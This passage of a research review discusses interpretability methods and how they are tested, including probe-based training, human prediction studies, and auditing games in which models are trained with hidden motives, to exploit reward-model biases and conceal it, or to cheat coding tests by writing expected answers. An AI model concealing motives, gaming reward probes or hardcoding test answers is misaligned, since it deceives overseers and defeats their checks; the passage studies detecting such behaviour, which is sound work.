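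After training on tens of thousands of such examples, the models could answer new questions better than chance. A model generally explained itself better than a different model could explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests the models used some access to their own hidden states, since general knowledge of how language models behave would have helped the other model just as much.

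The method has two weaknesses. When a model is trained to explain what its internal directions mean, the training answers come from after-the-fact tools such as sparse autoencoders. Random baselines have matched sparse autoencoders on several measures, so the model could learn to repeat the tools' mistakes. The training questions are also limited to ones that an experiment can settle. Developers most want to know whether a model has a hidden aim, and rerunning the model can't answer that.

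Mayne and colleagues, cited by Davies and Bearman, tested 18 frontier models and argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models' explanations of themselves help to predict what they will do. Barez and colleagues list models that interpret themselves as one of six main orientations in interpretability research. They also describe LatentQA, in which researchers train a language model to answer questions about a network's hidden states.

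### When structure helps

Goodfire's intentional design would go further and use interpretability tools during training. Software breaks each update into labelled parts, and a person or another model decides which parts the network should learn. Directly blocking the unwanted part fails, as with the network that kept talking like a pirate, but Goodfire reports that gentler methods work. It argues that this gives interpretability a useful measure of progress, which is whether the tools make training produce the desired result. That is easier to measure than how well someone understands the network, but a tool could help a developer steer a network that no one can explain.

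Goodfire's best evidence concerns false statements. It uses a probe that estimates from a network's hidden states whether a sentence is made up. If training rewards a model for satisfying a probe on its own hidden states, the model can change those states and keep making things up. Goodfire instead has a frozen copy of the model read the text and applies the probe to the copy. The same text then always gets the same score, so the model can raise its reward only by writing something different. The company says this held up through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The probe even continued to work on the trained model itself, which surprised the researchers.

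The frozen copy prevents one way of gaming the measure, but a model could still learn to phrase false statements in ways that the copy does not recognise. Goodfire would therefore test the finished model with different tools from those used in training. It concedes that the two sets of tools would not be fully independent, because most current tools share an assumption about how networks store features.

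A structural constraint goes further than any of these measures because it removes options before training starts. Training cannot give a neuron with five inputs a hidden sixth, and a logit defined as a sum of concept contributions remains that sum whatever the model learns. A penalty only makes some options less rewarding, and training pushes the model toward the easiest way to avoid it.

But a constraint guarantees only what follows from the structure. Five inputs are easy to check, but the wiring doesn't determine what they mean. Although the contributions of named concepts always add up, a concept can still leak information that its name doesn't cover. Guide Labs' labels and losses are meant to make each concept match its name, but a model can satisfy these targets in unintended ways.

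The chain of thought also depends on both architecture and training. A network of fixed depth has to pass a long calculation through its written tokens, even without a reward for doing so. Whether the tokens mean what they appear to mean depends on training, and leaving the text ungraded seems to work better than grading it. A developer who wanted to keep the chain of thought informative could limit the number of loops through the network's layers and leave the text ungraded. The interpretability penalty would then be the capability that extra loops would have added, which a developer can measure by training the same model with and without them.

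## Tests with human and AI readers

Reducing an interpretability loss is worthwhile only if it helps readers understand the model better. Researchers test readers' understanding in three main ways. In a prediction test, the reader predicts what the model will do with a new or altered input. In an error test, the reader tries to notice when an output is badly wrong. In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden flaw in a model and the reader tries to identify it.

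### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran prediction and error tests on about 3,800 people in four experiments. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood using a linear model with either two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Both models gave the same rounded prices for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what people saw.

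In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed best. People who saw all eight weights guessed worse than those who saw no weights. Participants did not follow the simple, visible model more closely, although most would have made better estimates by copying its predictions.

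The error test used a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. Yet people who could see this weight on the screen gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

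The other two experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. When participants estimated every price before they saw a model, seeing the weights did no harm. When a message pointed out the odd combination of rooms, people corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. Whether people catch a model's errors can therefore depend on the interface, which no training objective controls.

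The participants were members of the public using one small linear model, and specialists might do better. The researchers designed the odd apartments by reading the model's weights and seeing that it would overvalue bathrooms. Visible weights therefore did help people who had time and were looking for faults, as advocates of such models promise.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that even with fully correct explanations, only some participants learned to predict an AI's decisions, and several of those named the wrong feature when asked for the AI's rule. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and then mainly among those who predicted well. Asking readers whether they understand a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

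### Whether people recognise the concepts

Madsen and colleagues tested something narrower, which was whether the concept names on the Atlas list make sense to people. For each concept they collected the words that are unusually common in its passages, measured by

lift = frequency of the word in the concept's passages / frequency of the word in all passages

If "goalkeeper" makes up 0.2 percent of the words in passages about football and 0.001 percent of all words, its lift is 200.

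In the first phase, nine people saw only these words for 100 concepts, ten from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest. They wrote a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how well the words formed a recognizable concept. Of 303 ratings, 55 percent were 4 or 5 and 17 percent were 1 or 2. Agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation (the estimated share of variation in ratings that reflects differences between concepts) of 0.43. All the raters agreed on whether the words were coherent for 53 percent of the concepts, compared with about 26 percent expected if three raters each said yes at random 55 percent of the time.

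In the second phase, eight people scored possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them. Atlas names averaged 3.98, and names by participants from the first phase averaged 3.50. Names taken from similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less. This is a good result for Atlas, because the human writers worked from the same words that the raters used to judge the names, while the language model worked from the pipeline's tags.

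Madsen and colleagues calculate that about 20 fully rated concepts would be enough to detect a difference of this size more than 99 percent of the time. But they treat the observed difference as the true one, so the calculation adds little to the result. It also does not measure the quality of the other 33,700 names. Science makes up 38 percent of the list but supplied only ten of the 100 concepts, so the averages do not describe the list as a whole. They acknowledge that some word lists were noisy, that some concepts needed expert raters, and that people judged the names against words instead of the original passages.

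The study measured which names people preferred, not how often they came up with the same name as Atlas. It didn't involve Steerling-8B, so it could not detect leakage, and nobody tried to predict the model's output from its concepts. Madsen and colleagues treat the study as support for using a language model to rate concept alignment at scale, but it did not compare the language model's ratings with people's.

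### Auditing games

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training text included documents about an invented research paper. That paper listed 52 supposed biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Auditors saw odd habits and had to find the one motive behind them.

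*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded. A team that has learned the answer can't play again, so researchers have since replaced the human auditors with AI agents. AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one extra kind of tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

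With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having a helper model write many varied fragments of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, which didn't require access to the target's internals. Five tools that read or changed hidden states raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four points on models with the strongest training against confessing.

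The AI agents reading the tools' output were part of the problem. In models that cheated by writing the expected test answers into their code, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming problems. The agents saw these features but still asked generic coding questions, so they missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it the tool-to-agent gap.

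Access to internals helped more in the Haiku game than in AuditBench. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another copy to rebuild the hidden state from the description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AI auditors with these descriptions found the hidden motive 12 to 15 percent of the time without seeing the training data. Auditors without them succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The reason may be that AuditBench's auditors were looking for planted behaviours, which the right prompt can bring out, whereas a model may never state its motive.

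These success rates are too low for a failed search to be reassuring. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and an auditor that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the auditor finds 58 percent of flaws, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 10 percent. If it finds 15 percent, the chance falls to about 18 percent. Real auditors do raise false alarms, and AuditBench can't be used to measure how often, because every model in it had a planted behaviour.

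Planted flaws may also be easier to read than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30.

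They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Three tools that read hidden states, including sparse autoencoders and the descriptions in words, did not improve its predictions or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier games with planted flaws. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted flaw shows up as content that doesn't belong in the conversation, while the cause of a natural mistake is already in the prompt. A reader needs to know that the input names caused the mistake, but the tools usually show only that the model represents both. The descriptions in words included a causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered.

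All these games and predictions used ordinary models, so they test tools applied after training. Readers could take the same prediction test on Steerling-8B, whose concept module links concepts to the output, and on an ordinary model of similar ability. Comparing the results would show whether that link helps them.

### When the reader is an AI

People could not have done most of this work. AuditBench required more than 11,000 runs, and each of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost one or two dollars. At the rate of Guide Labs' first phase, rating every concept on the Atlas list would take about 100,000 human responses. AI readers also weaken the compression argument, which depends on readers being able to hold only a paragraph in mind. A language model can work through a much longer explanation, though anything it reports to a person still has to be short.

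The person must then trust the AI reader, which Shen calls a second-order trust problem. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions their system produced often contained false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. Training made the descriptions more useful for reconstructing the model's hidden states, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

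Readers can check a description's claims about the text but not its claims about what the model suspects or intends, so the researchers tested whether the descriptions changed in the expected direction. When they rewrote safety tests to look more like real use, the descriptions mentioned the model's suspicion of being tested as often as before or less often. This is reasonable support for comparing sets of descriptions, but not for trusting any single one. Anthropic looks for themes across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

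Scores for AI-written explanations also have problems. *DECODE* (2026) reports that AI explainers often contradict each other about the same sparse autoencoder entry, that measures can disagree about the same explanation, and that there is no correct answer to check against. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines structural shortcuts in the data used for scoring. One of its controls trains the scoring model with the explanation left blank, since a scorer that does well without an explanation is not measuring its quality. Testing on new text helps, as it did for the AI-written descriptions of single weights. An AI reader's own confidence is a weak guide, since models can be very sure of explanations of computations they have not learned to analyse, as Barez and colleagues note.

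### Which tests training can use

The prediction test is the best candidate for a training contract because the right answer comes from running the model, so no person has to provide it. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Their predictions improved on kinds of prompt they hadn't been trained on, including exam questions with planted hints, and came close to Opus 4.8's accuracy.

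But a model can learn to predict its own behaviour without becoming easier to understand. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same data, it predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did. Their result therefore gives no evidence that the target has access to its own hidden states, whereas Li, Guo and colleagues did find such evidence. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. On new cases, the explanations helped weak AI readers predict the model but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A contract would therefore have to specify its intended readers, and the final test would need readers not used in training.

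Developers can use the error test in training only where someone knows the right answers, as in checkability training on school mathematics. Elsewhere, they can use it to check a finished model on unusual cases they have held back, with the same screen each time.

Auditing games are better used to test interpretability than to train for it. A developer could reward models for having flaws that auditors can find, but this might teach a model to reveal only planted flaws. The way researchers plant the flaw also strongly affects the results. In AuditBench, the tools' average success rate ranged from 22 to 51 percent, depending on the training method. For a fair test, researchers would plant the same flaws, in the same way, in an interpretable model and an ordinary one, and compare how often auditors find them.

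Tests with people are probably most useful as a check on the AI readers, whose scores could keep rising after people have stopped understanding the model any better. People can do this by repeating a sample of the predictions and audits.
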